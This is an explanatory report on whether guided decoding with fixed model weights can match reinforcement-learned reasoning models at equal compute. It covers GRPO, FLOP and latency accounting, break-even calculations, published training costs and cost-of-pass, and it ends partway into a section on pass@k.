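# Comparing guided decoding with reinforcement-learned reasoning models at equal compute

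## What are guided decoding and reinforcement-learned reasoning, and why compare them?

A language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers can improve its reasoning on problems like competition mathematics or programming in two broad ways. They can train it further with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network's weights to make correct answers more likely. Or they can use guided decoding, which leaves the weights unchanged and adds computation while the model generates text, for instance by generating many answers and picking one, or by steering each answer with a second model.

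Reinforcement learning requires a lot of computation once, during training, whereas guided decoding needs little or no training but uses extra computation on every question. A claim that one matches the other therefore means little without a count of the computation each uses. Most of the direct evidence comes from open models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, code and science questions, and it may not apply to the largest commercial systems.

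### Logits, probabilities and temperature

At each step, the network takes the prompt and everything generated so far and outputs a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one, then dividing each result by their total so that the probabilities add up to 1. For example, if there were only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials would be 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. A sampler picks one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

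The temperature $\tau$ divides every logit before the softmax. At $\tau = 0.5$, the logits in the example double, and the top token's probability rises from 67% to 87%. At $\tau = 2$, the logits halve, and that probability falls to 51%. As $\tau$ approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) describes temperature scaling as raising each token's probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescaling.

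The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Temperature adjusts each token's conditional probability separately, regardless of what could follow that token. Lowering it is therefore not the same as favoring answers that are probable as a whole. For example, a very likely next token can lead to many continuations of middling probability, while an unlikely one can lead to a single, highly probable continuation.

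### One round of GRPO

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. A common algorithm for it is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The company's later paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the settings for a model named DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It started from a base model (a language model fresh from pretraining, with no training for reasoning yet) of 671 billion parameters, far larger than the models in most comparisons, but the procedure is the same at any size. One round goes like this:

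1. The current model writes 16 complete answers, or rollouts, to each of 32 questions, at temperature 1. That makes 512 rollouts.
2. A program checks each one. In mathematics it compares the final answer with the known solution and awards 1 or 0; in programming it runs the code against test cases. The reasoning that leads up to the answer earns nothing for being sound. (DeepSeek added a separate reward for laying the answer out in the right format.)
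3. For each question, the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the rollout's advantage. If 4 of the 16 are right, each right one gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only 1 is right, it gets +3.87.
4. An update to the weights makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A clipping rule limits how much any one update can change, and a penalty discourages drift away from a reference model.

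Older methods trained a second network to predict the average reward, whereas GRPO calculates the average from the group. But if the rollouts in a group are all right or all wrong, their rewards have a standard deviation of zero. The usual convention, which *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) spells out, is to set all the group's advantages to zero, so the question contributes nothing to the reward signal. The model therefore learns from problems it already solves some of the time, which is one reason to suspect that RLVR amplifies abilities more than it creates them.

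Over 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million rollouts, R1-Zero's pass@1 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, a competition for strong American high-school students. Pass@1 is the chance that a single sampled answer is correct, averaged over problems. R1-Zero's answers also grew steadily longer during training, so one answer from the trained model takes more compute to generate than one from the base model.

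### RL models and distilled models

A model can learn to write long reasoning without undergoing reinforcement learning itself. In distillation, a stronger model writes out solutions, and another model, usually smaller, is trained to imitate them token by token. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is strictly an RL model, because DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model. DeepSeek-R1 went through two stages of imitation and two of reinforcement learning. The smaller models released with it, such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, are distilled. Because that model has "R1" in its name, readers can easily mistake its scores for the results of applying reinforcement learning to a model with 7 billion parameters.

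Mistaking a distilled model for an RL-trained one changes what a comparison measures. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that distillation can bring in reasoning patterns from the teacher that the base model lacks, whereas the RL models they tested stayed within what their base models could already produce. Resampling a small base model gives no access to a teacher many times its size, so guided decoding may lose to a distilled model for reasons unrelated to reinforcement learning. Some models combine both methods. DeepCoder-14B, one of the coding models in the same study, was trained with reinforcement learning on top of a distilled model, so the gain guided decoding has to match is DeepCoder's improvement over that distilled model.

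### Three kinds of guided decoding, and two ways to pick an answer

The term "guided decoding" has no settled meaning. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reserve it for one of the three families of methods in *Beyond Tokens*, their survey of decoding methods. This report uses it more broadly, for anything that changes how a model with fixed weights generates text.

The option that takes the least compute is to sample the base model differently. Low temperature favors more probable tokens at each step, while power sampling favors more probable whole answers, drawing each with probability proportional to the base model's probability raised to a power above 1.

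Other methods use a guide model, a second model that has already had the desired training. At each token, they add to the target model's logits either the guide's logits or the difference between the guide's logits and those of a counterpart without that training.

Another method, search with a learned scorer, uses a separate network trained to rate solutions or single steps. The network scores several partial solutions, and the search extends the high-scoring ones and drops the rest.

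Two simpler procedures serve as baselines throughout this literature. Majority voting samples several answers and returns the most frequent one. Best-of-N samples N answers and returns the one with the highest score, which may come from a learned scorer or from the model's own probabilities. Suppose that out of ten samples, four give the answer 12, three give 15, and three give other numbers. Majority voting returns 12. If 15 is correct, drawing more samples at the same odds makes voting more likely to return 12, but best-of-N still succeeds if one of the three correct samples scores highest. Both methods fail if no sample has the correct answer. Voting also needs answers that can be matched exactly, so it suits numbers better than programs.

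These procedures can also be used with RL-trained models. Majority voting raised R1-Zero's AIME score further, from 77.9% to 86.7%. An experiment that uses majority voting for the base model but takes a single answer from the RL model gives the extra samples to only one side.

### Why the two might come to the same thing

The case for expecting guided decoding to rival reinforcement learning starts from the penalty in step 4 of the GRPO round. Its usual form is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. With the base model as reference, training looks for the distribution $\pi$ over answers that maximises

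$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution, which Talwar and colleagues credit to Korbak and colleagues (2022) and which Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, proves step by step:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, \exp(r(y)/\beta)$$

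Here $Z$ is the sum of the rest of the expression over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The objective equals $\beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective.

With a reward of 1 or 0, the formula multiplies the probability of every correct answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, leaves the probabilities of wrong answers unchanged, and then rescales them all to sum to 1. If the base model is right 10% of the time, $\beta = 0.5$ raises that to 45% and $\beta = 0.1$ to 99.96%. The correct answers keep their proportions to one another, and any answer with zero probability under the base model stays at zero. The ideal outcome of training is therefore a reweighting of the base model's distribution, and in principle one could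 sample from the reweighted distribution at generation time without training. When $\beta$ is small, this takes little more than sampling from the base model until an answer passes the check.

RLVR has an answer key during training, but nobody has one for a new mathematics problem. Guided decoding therefore needs a substitute for $r$, and each of its three kinds uses a different one. Power sampling uses the base model's own log-probability. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) shows that with this reward, the formula above yields exactly the distribution that power sampling targets. The second kind uses a signal from a guide model that someone else has already trained, and the third uses a learned scorer's estimate of correctness.

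The distribution-sharpening hypothesis underlies much of this work. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) describes it as the view that reinforcement learning mainly concentrates probability on outputs the model already rates as likely and adds little new behaviour. Yue and colleagues make the related claim that the reasoning paths of RL models already lie within the base model's distribution. Their main evidence is that base models overtake their RL versions when both get many attempts per problem.

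People conflate the claim that training moves probability towards answers that were already likely with the claim that it moves probability towards correct answers among those that were already possible. Mittal and colleagues tested the first claim by running the same training procedure on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with two rewards. With correctness as the reward, the model finished at 66.9% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. With the original model's log-probability as the reward, it reached 63.5% at its best checkpoint but fell to 19.6% by the end, because the most probable texts tend to be short. On harder contests, with a 4-billion-parameter model, the correctness reward beat every form of sharpening they tried. This is decent evidence that, at least for models of this size, the correctness reward provides information that the model's own confidence lacks. It doesn't refute the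 claim by Yue and colleagues, since a correctness reward could work entirely by making correct answers that were already possible more likely.

### Where the argument gives way

The formula describes an exact optimum, which actual training runs may not reach. Fan notes that GRPO and its relatives optimise approximations to the objective. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) questions whether the token-by-token penalty in the original GRPO corresponds to the intended KL objective. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest version of the trained model every 400 steps, so the penalty never tied R1-Zero to its base model for long. In theory this is harmless, because if every 400-step stretch reached its optimum, the factors would multiply and the result would still be a reweighted base model with a smaller $\beta$. A more serious gap is that the formula treats each prompt separately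 and assumes a known reward, so it does not describe how a network generalises to problems outside its training set.

Many runs drop the penalty. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) omits it "to encourage exploration", and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) also omits it. Mittal and colleagues list several other large-scale efforts that omit it, and DeepSeek-R1 among those that keep it. The evidence for keeping it is mixed. *AGPO* (2026) tests a GRPO variant on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and reports pass@1 on the MATH benchmark of 77.2% with no penalty and 76.3% with $\beta = 0.001$. That gap is small, but scores were higher without the penalty on all five benchmarks. However, performance declined during very long training without the penalty. In the from-scratch experiments of *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without a penalty collapsed when rewards were sparse.

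At $\beta = 0$ the formula no longer applies. Any model that always answers correctly is then optimal, whether it keeps the base model's variety or writes the same memorised solution every time. The base model still matters, because training starts from it and uses the model's own rollouts. But experiments are needed to find out how closely the trained model resembles a reweighted base model.

Even where the formula holds, sampling from the target distribution may take far more compute than training a model towards it. If the base model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, sampling until an answer passes takes a thousand answers on average and requires a checker. An RL model that has learned to solve such problems needs one or two answers. Sampling schemes that use less compute face the difficulty that $Z$ sums over every possible text. Tomihari and Sato prove that, for the power distribution,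 adjusting only the next token cannot in general reproduce the target without information about the text still to come, and Talwar and colleagues find that the published samplers fail to reach it at realistic compute budgets. But when Tomihari and Sato trained a model on the output of power sampling, it matched or exceeded the sampler in some of their tests with much less compute per answer.

The budget therefore determines what a comparison can show. With one sample from each model, the RL model does better on problems where training has raised the probability of a correct answer. With unlimited samples and a perfect checker, the base model solves every problem whose solution has a nonzero probability, but Yue and colleagues point out that picking tokens uniformly at random would too.

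## Which costs count, and how are they added up?

If a method needs an investment $F$ before the first question and then spends $c$ on each question, answering $n$ questions costs

$$F + nc$$

Training an RL model makes $F$ large, while guided decoding makes $c$ large. Comparisons go wrong when they leave out $F$ or count only part of $c$. The choice of unit can also change which method appears to use less compute.

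### Counting operations for one answer

Computation is usually measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. To process a token, a model uses each of its parameters about once, in one multiplication and one addition, so a model with $P$ parameters uses about $2P$ FLOPs per token. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only part of the network, $P$ counts only the parameters in that part. This rule of thumb is accurate enough to distinguish methods whose compute differs by a factor of two.

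When a method runs several models, their costs add up:

$$c \approx \sum_m 2 P_m N_m$$

Here $P_m$ is the size of model $m$ and $N_m$ is the number of tokens it processes, including tokens it only reads and tokens that don't appear in the final answer.

A target model with 32 billion parameters uses $2 \times 32 \times 10^9 \times 10^4 = 6.4 \times 10^{14}$ FLOPs to write an answer of 10,000 tokens on its own. Suppose it is guided by two models of 1.5 billion parameters each, one trained for reasoning and one not. All three models process every token, so the total size is 35 billion parameters and the answer takes 35/32, or about 1.09, times as much compute. A single guide as large as the target would instead double the compute.

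Best-of-N uses N times the compute of a single plain answer, before any scoring. Scoring by the target's own probabilities adds almost no compute, because the target has already calculated them. A separate scorer has to process every answer once. For a 32-billion-parameter target, best-of-16 with a 7-billion-parameter scorer uses $16 \times (32 + 7)/32$, or 19.5, times the compute of the plain answer. With a scorer as large as the target, it uses 32 times as much.

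Discarded text is the easiest item to miss because the length of the final answer doesn't include it. Foresight sampling generates several short continuations of each candidate step, uses them to score the step, and then discards them. *Martingale Foresight Sampling* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) tries to give this method a firmer mathematical basis. With four candidate steps of 50 tokens and four 200-token continuations of each, choosing one step takes 3,400 generated tokens, of which 50 are kept. The usual sampler for power sampling also discards text, because it repeatedly rewrites parts of a draft and rejects some of the rewrites.

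A method's settings don't always determine how many tokens it discards. Li and colleagues' method drops a partial answer once its score falls too far behind the best one, and stops looking ahead altogether when even the best next step is expected to bring almost no improvement. It therefore uses more tokens on some problems than on others, and the only reliable way to get $N_m$ is to count tokens while the method runs.

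### Attention makes long answers cost more per token

The $2P$ rule leaves out attention, in which each layer compares the new token with every earlier token and then takes a weighted sum over them. This adds about $4 \times \text{layers} \times \text{width}$ FLOPs for each earlier token, where width is the number of values representing a token in each layer.

For each token it generates, a 32-billion-parameter model with 64 layers and a width of 5,120 uses 64 billion FLOPs for its parameters, plus 1.3 million for attention to each earlier token. Attention uses as much compute as the parameters only after about 49,000 tokens. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 28 layers and a width of 1,536, this happens after about 17,000. Counting attention therefore slightly raises the relative compute of small guides. Over a 16,000-token answer, it raises the multiplier for the two-guide example from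 1.09 to about 1.12.

For very long answers the effect is large. Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Cache*, add up the attention cost of $N$ generated tokens after a prompt of $C$ tokens and get a total proportional to

$$NC + \tfrac{1}{2}N(N+1)$$

which grows roughly with the square of the answer's length once $N$ is much larger than $C$. Their own method avoids most of this. The model writes up to 16,000 tokens, condenses them into a summary of at most 2,048, discards the original reasoning and starts again from the summary. The context never grows beyond one round. Over $T$ rounds, the attention cost is therefore about $T$ times lower than for a single answer of the same total length. The saving in total FLOPs is smaller than that, since both approaches still spend $2P$ on every token.

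Wu and colleagues also timed the two approaches on 30 competition problems, with eight answers running in parallel for each. As the answers got longer, the summary method kept producing the same number of tokens per second, while ordinary generation slowed rapidly. They ran ordinary generation on the better-optimized software, so if anything the test understates the difference.

### The same methods in other units

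The table below compares five ways of using the same 32-billion-parameter target model, where a plain answer is 10,000 tokens long. The FLOP column excludes attention, and the memory column is based on two bytes per parameter.

| Method | FLOPs, relative to one answer | Tokens the target generates | Tokens in sequence | Memory for weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 64 GB |
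| Target with two 1.5B guides | 1.09 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 70 GB |
| Target with one guide of equal size | 2 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 128 GB |
| Majority vote over 16 answers | 16 | 160,000 | 10,000 | 64 GB |
| One answer 16 times as long | 16 | 160,000 | 160,000 | 64 GB |

Counting only the target's tokens leaves out the guide's compute, even if the guide doubles the FLOPs. A 16-way vote gets the same count as a single answer if the experimenter counts only sequential tokens (those that have to come one after another).

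*Reasoning Cache* contains a good example of the second problem. Wu and colleagues plot accuracy against the sequential token budget, both for single answers and for a 16-way majority vote, and they note that the vote's total budget is 16 times what the axis shows. Voting improves accuracy at the same sequential budget, but at a total budget of 256,000 tokens, one long chain of summaries does clearly better than a vote over 16 answers of 16,000 tokens each.

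The same paper directly compares decoding with reinforcement learning, and the result depends on the token budget. The starting point is Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a 4-billion-parameter model that had already been through instruction training. It scores 39.8% on the November 2025 problems of HMMT, a student mathematics tournament. After GRPO training, with answers of up to 32,000 tokens, it scores 48.3%. Without GRPO training, it reaches 56.7% with the summary method, but on a budget of 192,000 tokens, six times as large, so the two scores are not directly comparable. With the summary method and the same 192,000 tokens, the GRPO-trained model reaches 60.2%.

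Latency, the time a user waits, depends only partly on FLOPs. To generate each token, a chip has to read all the model's weights from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic when the model is generating a single answer. Sixteen answers generated in parallel can share each read of the weights. The chip also has to read the key-value cache, which stores intermediate attention results for every earlier token so that the model doesn't have to recompute them.

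Suppose the cache takes a quarter of a megabyte per token, and a chip with enough memory for everything reads 3.2 terabytes per second. Then, at best, one answer of 10,000 tokens takes about 3.4 minutes, a vote over 16 such answers generated in parallel takes 4.4 minutes, and one answer of 160,000 tokens takes 70 minutes. The vote and the long answer generate the same number of tokens and end up with the same 40 GB of cache, although generating the vote's answers one after another would use less memory and take longer. Once attention is included, the long answer takes about 2.4 times as many FLOPs as the vote.

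The vote has low latency only when the server has spare capacity. On a busy server that processes many users' questions together, the 15 additional answers take up capacity that would otherwise serve other people, so FLOPs become a better measure of the resources the vote uses.

A scorer and a guide of the same size can also differ in latency. The scorer receives finished answers and can process all their tokens at once, so it adds many FLOPs but little delay. A guide must produce its logits before the target can choose each token. If both run on one chip, a guide as large as the target roughly doubles the generation time. Even small guides can slow generation by more than their 9% share of the FLOPs, because the models have to exchange results at every token. Comparisons therefore need both the FLOP ratio and measured throughput, like that reported for ThinkLogit, a method that steers a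 large model with small guides.

Price also depends on how the compute is bought. Someone who rents chips by the hour pays for time and memory, while someone who buys tokens pays the provider's price, which includes a profit margin and can change even when the computation stays the same. Token buyers usually can't use a guide at all, because commercial services rarely return the logits for the whole vocabulary.

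### When does the training pay for itself?

Training takes about $8P$ FLOPs for each token of a rollout. Generating the token takes $2P$. Updating the weights takes about $6P$, with $2P$ used to run the text through the network again and about $4P$ to work backwards through it and calculate how each parameter should change.

Suppose a training run uses $R$ rollouts with an average length of $L_{\text{train}}$ tokens, and the finished RL model writes answers of $L_{\text{RL}}$ tokens. The competing guided decoder costs $m$ times as much as a plain answer of $L$ tokens from the untrained model. The two approaches cost the same after $n^*$ queries, where

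$$8P R L_{\text{train}} + n^* \cdot 2P L_{\text{RL}} = n^* \cdot m \cdot 2P L$$

Solving for $n^*$ gives

$$n^* = \frac{4 R L_{\text{train}}}{mL - L_{\text{RL}}}$$

The size of the model has dropped out, so the result is the same for 1.5 billion parameters as for 32 billion.

Take 7,500 training problems, the number in the training set of the MATH benchmark, with 16 rollouts each and one pass through the set. That is 120,000 rollouts. Assume that all answers have equal length and that the guided decoder uses ten times the tokens of a plain answer. Then

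$$n^* = \frac{120{,}000 \times 8}{2 \times 9} \approx 53{,}000$$

queries for each pass of training. Put another way, one pass costs as much as 480,000 plain answers, and the RL model recovers nine of them with every query. A research group that tests a method on 500 problems with 16 samples each makes 8,000 queries and never gets near the break-even point. A popular service gets there quickly.

The answer depends heavily on two of the assumptions, the value of $m$ and equal answer length. RL models often write longer answers, as R1-Zero did. In the right-hand column below, the RL model's answers are three times as long, both during training and afterwards, and everything else is unchanged.

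| Guided decoder | Cost multiplier $m$ | Break-even, equal lengths | Break-even, RL answers three times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two 1.5B guides on a 32B target | 1.09 | 5.1 million | never |
| One guide of equal size | 2 | 480,000 | never |
| Ten times the tokens | 10 | 53,000 | 206,000 |
| Majority vote over 16 answers | 16 | 32,000 | 111,000 |

"Never" means that a single answer from the RL model already takes more compute than a guided one. This comparison is probably too generous to the guides, because a target steered by a reasoning model is likely to write longer answers as well. Even with answers of equal length, the small guides use far less compute until the number of queries reaches the millions, provided they achieve the same accuracy and their training isn't counted.

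The example counts only one pass, but real runs rarely stop there, and each further pass adds another 53,000 queries to the break-even. With R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts, the break-even against a tenfold decoder would be about 2.4 million queries. If training includes a KL penalty, the reference model must also process every rollout, which adds $2P$ per token and raises the 53,000 to about 67,000. The calculation also leaves out prompts, evaluation during training, failed runs and idle hardware.

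The $8P$ figure also understates training compute because it ignores attention. Wu and colleagues calculate that once attention dominates, the compute for a training step grows with the square of the rollout length. They could not reliably run ordinary reinforcement learning on their 4-billion-parameter model with rollouts longer than 32,000 tokens.

Most of these omissions favor reinforcement learning, so 53,000 is closer to a lower bound than to a typical figure for a decoder that uses this much compute.

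### What published training runs have cost

Developers usually report training in GPU-hours, meaning one processor for one hour. Unlike FLOPs, GPU-hours include idle time, but the amount of computation a chip can do in an hour varies widely between generations.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that training R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 H800 GPUs, or about 101,000 GPU-hours. That is about 69 GPU-seconds for each of the 5.3 million rollouts, including generation and weight updates. Training R1 took another 80 hours on the same GPUs, or 41,000 GPU-hours, and creating the data for the imitation stages took another 5,000 GPU-hours.

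The press reported that R1 cost $294,000. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* says this was on top of about $6 million for the underlying model. In *deepseek v3*, the programmer Simon Willison quotes DeepSeek's figures for its V3 model as 2,788,000 H800 GPU-hours at an estimated $5,576,000, or $2 an hour. R1-Zero, R1 and the data together took about 147,000 GPU-hours, which comes to $294,000 at the same rate. The reported figure therefore appears to be the rental price of the final runs. It excludes the underlying model, and apparently also DeepSeek's earlier experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model with older chips.

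Pretraining can fairly be left out when both methods start from the same base model, because both need it. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. Even when reinforcement learning takes little compute compared with pretraining, it can still take much more than generating a few thousand guided answers.

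Khatri and colleagues ran the largest open study of how reinforcement learning improves with compute. It used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips, including one run of 100,000 GPU-hours on a model with only 8 billion parameters. They fitted the pass rate $R_C$ after an amount of compute $C$ to the curve

$$R_C - R_0 = (A - R_0)\,\frac{1}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

where $R_0$ is the starting pass rate, $A$ the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ the compute that achieves half of the possible gain, and $B$ the steepness. They fitted it to the first half of the 8-billion-parameter run, and the second half closely followed the prediction. Their validation problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so the fit says less about new kinds of questions.

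On this curve, the training compute to count depends on how much of the possible gain is chosen as the target. If $B$ is 1, for example, reaching 90% of the possible gain takes nine times $C_{\text{mid}}$, and reaching 95% takes 19 times. A guided decoder that has to match only 90% of the gain should therefore be compared with a run that uses less than half the compute of one that reaches 95%. Counting the compute of the full run while requiring the decoder to match only part of the gain would bias the comparison in favor of guided decoding.

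The training setup matters too. When Khatri and colleagues calculated the final layer's logits at higher numerical precision, the ceiling $A$ rose from 0.52 to 0.61. A different way of scheduling the work reached about the same ceiling with much less compute, mainly because processors spent less time waiting for each other. An experimenter could therefore give both sides equal GPU-hours and still compare guided decoding with a needlessly weak RL model.

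Small training runs can use thousands of times less compute. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) trains one model to write summaries for a second model, a solver whose weights stay fixed. With 4 billion parameters in each model, 80 training steps took between 14.6 and 18.0 GPU-hours on H100 chips. With a 1.7-billion-parameter summarizer and a 1.5-billion-parameter solver, they took 8.1 GPU-hours.

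The compute totals for these runs also depend on what is counted. In the 4-billion-parameter runs, one of the three GPUs only ran the fixed solver, which was needed to score the summaries. Counting only the model being trained would leave out a third of the hardware. In the mathematics run, the measured training steps used 715 GPU-seconds each, while the hardware allocation came to 809 GPU-seconds per step.

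### Should guided decoding pay for its guides?

A researcher who downloads a trained guide spends no compute on training it, but the same researcher could often download a trained RL model too. When both are public, the comparison should count training compute for both or for neither. If training is left out, only the compute used per answer is compared.

Counting the guide's training compute changes little when the guide is small. Suppose a 1.5-billion-parameter guide is trained with the same recipe that would train the 32-billion-parameter target. At equal answer lengths, training the guide takes 1.5/32, or about 5%, of the compute needed to train the target. The second guide is the untrained version of the first, so there is only one training run to include. Including it moves the break-even point from 5.12 million queries per pass to 4.88 million.

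If the guide is as large as the target, guided decoding takes more total compute than training the target itself, however many answers are generated. Training the guide takes as much compute as training the target would have, and each answer then takes twice as much. Guided decoding could still make sense if the target had some other training that developers wanted to preserve, or if one guide served several targets.

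Reuse is probably the best economic argument for guides. If a developer has ten targets of 32 billion parameters, training them all by reinforcement learning takes ten full runs, whereas a single guide might serve all ten, and each target would account for a tenth of the guide's training compute. The target and the guide need matching vocabularies for their logits to be added directly, which in practice tends to restrict reuse to one family of models. The tenfold saving also exists only if developers use the guide with all ten targets. A paper that tests one target but divides the guide's training compute by ten assumes this reuse without showing it.

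Distilled guides raise a harder problem, because someone also had to train the teacher. For a guide distilled from R1, counting all of the teacher's training compute would add about 147,000 GPU-hours for the reinforcement learning and another 2.8 million for the underlying model, which would make guided decoding look absurdly compute-intensive. If none of it is counted, the comparison leaves out the compute used to train the much larger model whose abilities the method draws on.

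One compromise is to count only the extra compute used to generate the teacher's solutions for the guide and to train the guide on them. This is the right figure for a developer deciding what to do next, because the teacher exists whether or not anyone distills from it. DeepSeek used 5,000 GPU-hours to create imitation data, which suggests that the extra compute is small compared with training the teacher.

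The compute used to train a distilled guide is the wrong figure for judging whether decoding can replace reinforcement learning, because the guide imitates solutions that would not exist if R1 had not been trained by reinforcement learning. An experiment with such a guide can show that reinforcement learning need not be repeated for every model, but not that it was unnecessary. The cleanest comparison would use a guide trained by its own reinforcement learning, from the same family and on the same problems as the RL model, and would include the guide's training in the total compute.

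### Tuning costs something on both sides

Papers seldom describe the experiments that came before the final run, which can use more compute than the run itself. In the study by Khatri and colleagues, the largest run accounted for about a quarter of the GPU-hours. The study set out to compare many recipes, so its total is not the compute needed to produce one RL model. Other developers can now use the resulting recipe without repeating the search. *DeepLoop* (2026), which is about a different way of building language models rather than reinforcement learning, is unusual in disclosing the compute used for exploratory work. Its reported language-modeling experiments took about 3,700 H200 GPU-hours, and exploratory work left out of the paper took another 7,000.

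Guided decoding needs tuning as well, so tuning compute should not be counted against RL alone. Li and colleagues' method has settings for the number of partial answers, the number of continuations, the temperature, and the thresholds for dropping a partial answer and for stopping. Suppose a researcher tries 50 combinations of settings on 500 problems, with a decoder that uses ten times the compute of a plain answer. The tuning then takes as much compute as 250,000 plain answers, or about half of the training pass in the break-even example. $F$ is therefore substantial even though people describe the method as free of training.

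How to count the compute used to tune a decoder again depends on reuse. If the settings carry over to new models and subjects, the search for them is needed only once. If the decoder needs retuning for every benchmark, that tuning belongs in the comparison as much as a training run does. Tuning on the test problems themselves is worse than miscounting compute, because it also inflates the score.

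### Cost per correct answer

The break-even calculation assumes that both methods are equally accurate, which they usually are not. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, propose a measure that combines accuracy with price. If one attempt at a problem costs $C$ on average and succeeds with probability $R$, the expected cost of obtaining a correct answer is

$$v = \frac{C}{R}$$

because it takes $1/R$ independent attempts on average to get the first success. A model that never solves the problem has an infinite cost-of-pass.

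In the running example, a plain answer takes 1 unit of compute. Suppose the RL model uses 1 unit per attempt and succeeds 60% of the time, while a guided decoder uses 10 units and succeeds 50% of the time. On a single problem, their costs-of-pass are 1.7 and 20. The same formula can include training by adding $F/n$ to the compute for each attempt, where $F$ is the training compute and $n$ is the number of attempts. With 480,000 units of training, the two methods have equal costs-of-pass after about 44,000 attempts. The break-even point would be about 53,000 if the calculation ignored the RL model's higher success rate.

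Erol and colleagues calculated cost-of-pass in dollars, from token prices, for ten models from 2024 and early 2025. For each problem, they used the model's cost-of-pass or a human expert's estimated fee, whichever was lower. On AIME 2024, the average was $3.41 with DeepSeek-R1 and $14.01 with GPT-4o, a large model without special reasoning training. On two-digit addition, which all the models handle well, the small Llama-3.1-8B was cheaper, at $0.000048 per correct answer compared with $0.0018 for DeepSeek-R1. Because these comparisons are between different models from different companies, they can't isolate what reinforcement learning contributed. Dollar figures also go out of date quickly. Between May 2024 and February 2025, the lowest available cost-of-pass on the MATH500 problems halved about every 2.6 months.

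In the cost-of-pass results, majority voting with three or four votes brought no economic gain on any of six datasets. This follows from the definition of cost-of-pass, so it is not strong evidence against spending more compute at generation time. If one answer costs $C$ and is right with probability $R$, its cost-of-pass is $C/R$. A vote over $k$ independent answers costs $kC$, and it can be right only if at least one of them is right, which has probability at most $kR$. The cost-of-pass of the vote is therefore at least $kC/kR = C/R$, the same as for a single answer. Apart from small savings on a shared prompt, voting can't lower the cost-of-pass, however much it improves accuracy. The same is true of best-of-N, even with a perfect scorer.

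Cost-of-pass assumes that one can recognize a correct answer and stop. That is realistic for a program with a full set of tests, where it makes sense to retry until the tests pass. In a mathematics problem with no answer key, a wrong answer looks much like a right one, and a user may gladly pay for 16 answers to get one that is more reliable. The useful figures for that user are the accuracy of the one answer the method returns and the full cost of producing it.

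The argument doesn't extend to methods that change the answers instead of drawing more of the same. Self-refinement, in which a model criticizes and revises its own answer, lowered the cost-of-pass by 24.9% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but brought no gain on either of the two competition-mathematics sets. Having the model estimate a token budget and then answer within it lowered the cost-of-pass by 66.6% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and by 16.6% on AIME 2024. Guide models and step-by-step search also change the distribution of answers, so they could in principle lower the cost-of-pass, but only if accuracy rises by a larger factor than the cost. Accuracy would have to rise by a factor of more than 1.09 with the two small guides, and more than ten with a decoder that uses ten times the tokens. A tenfold rise is impossible on any problem that the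 model already solves more than 10% of the time.

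## What do pass@1 and pass@k measure, and when do they disagree?

Pass@1 is the chance that a single sampled answer is correct, averaged over all problems. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Models with the same pass@1 can differ widely in pass@k. For example, a model that solves every problem half the time and one that always solves the same half of the problems both have a pass@1 of 50%, but with ten attempts per problem, the first solves nearly all of them and the second still solves half. Much of the argument over whether RLVR adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable depends on comparing these two scores.

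### Estimating pass@k

Suppose a model solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$ on each attempt. Over $M$ problems,

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

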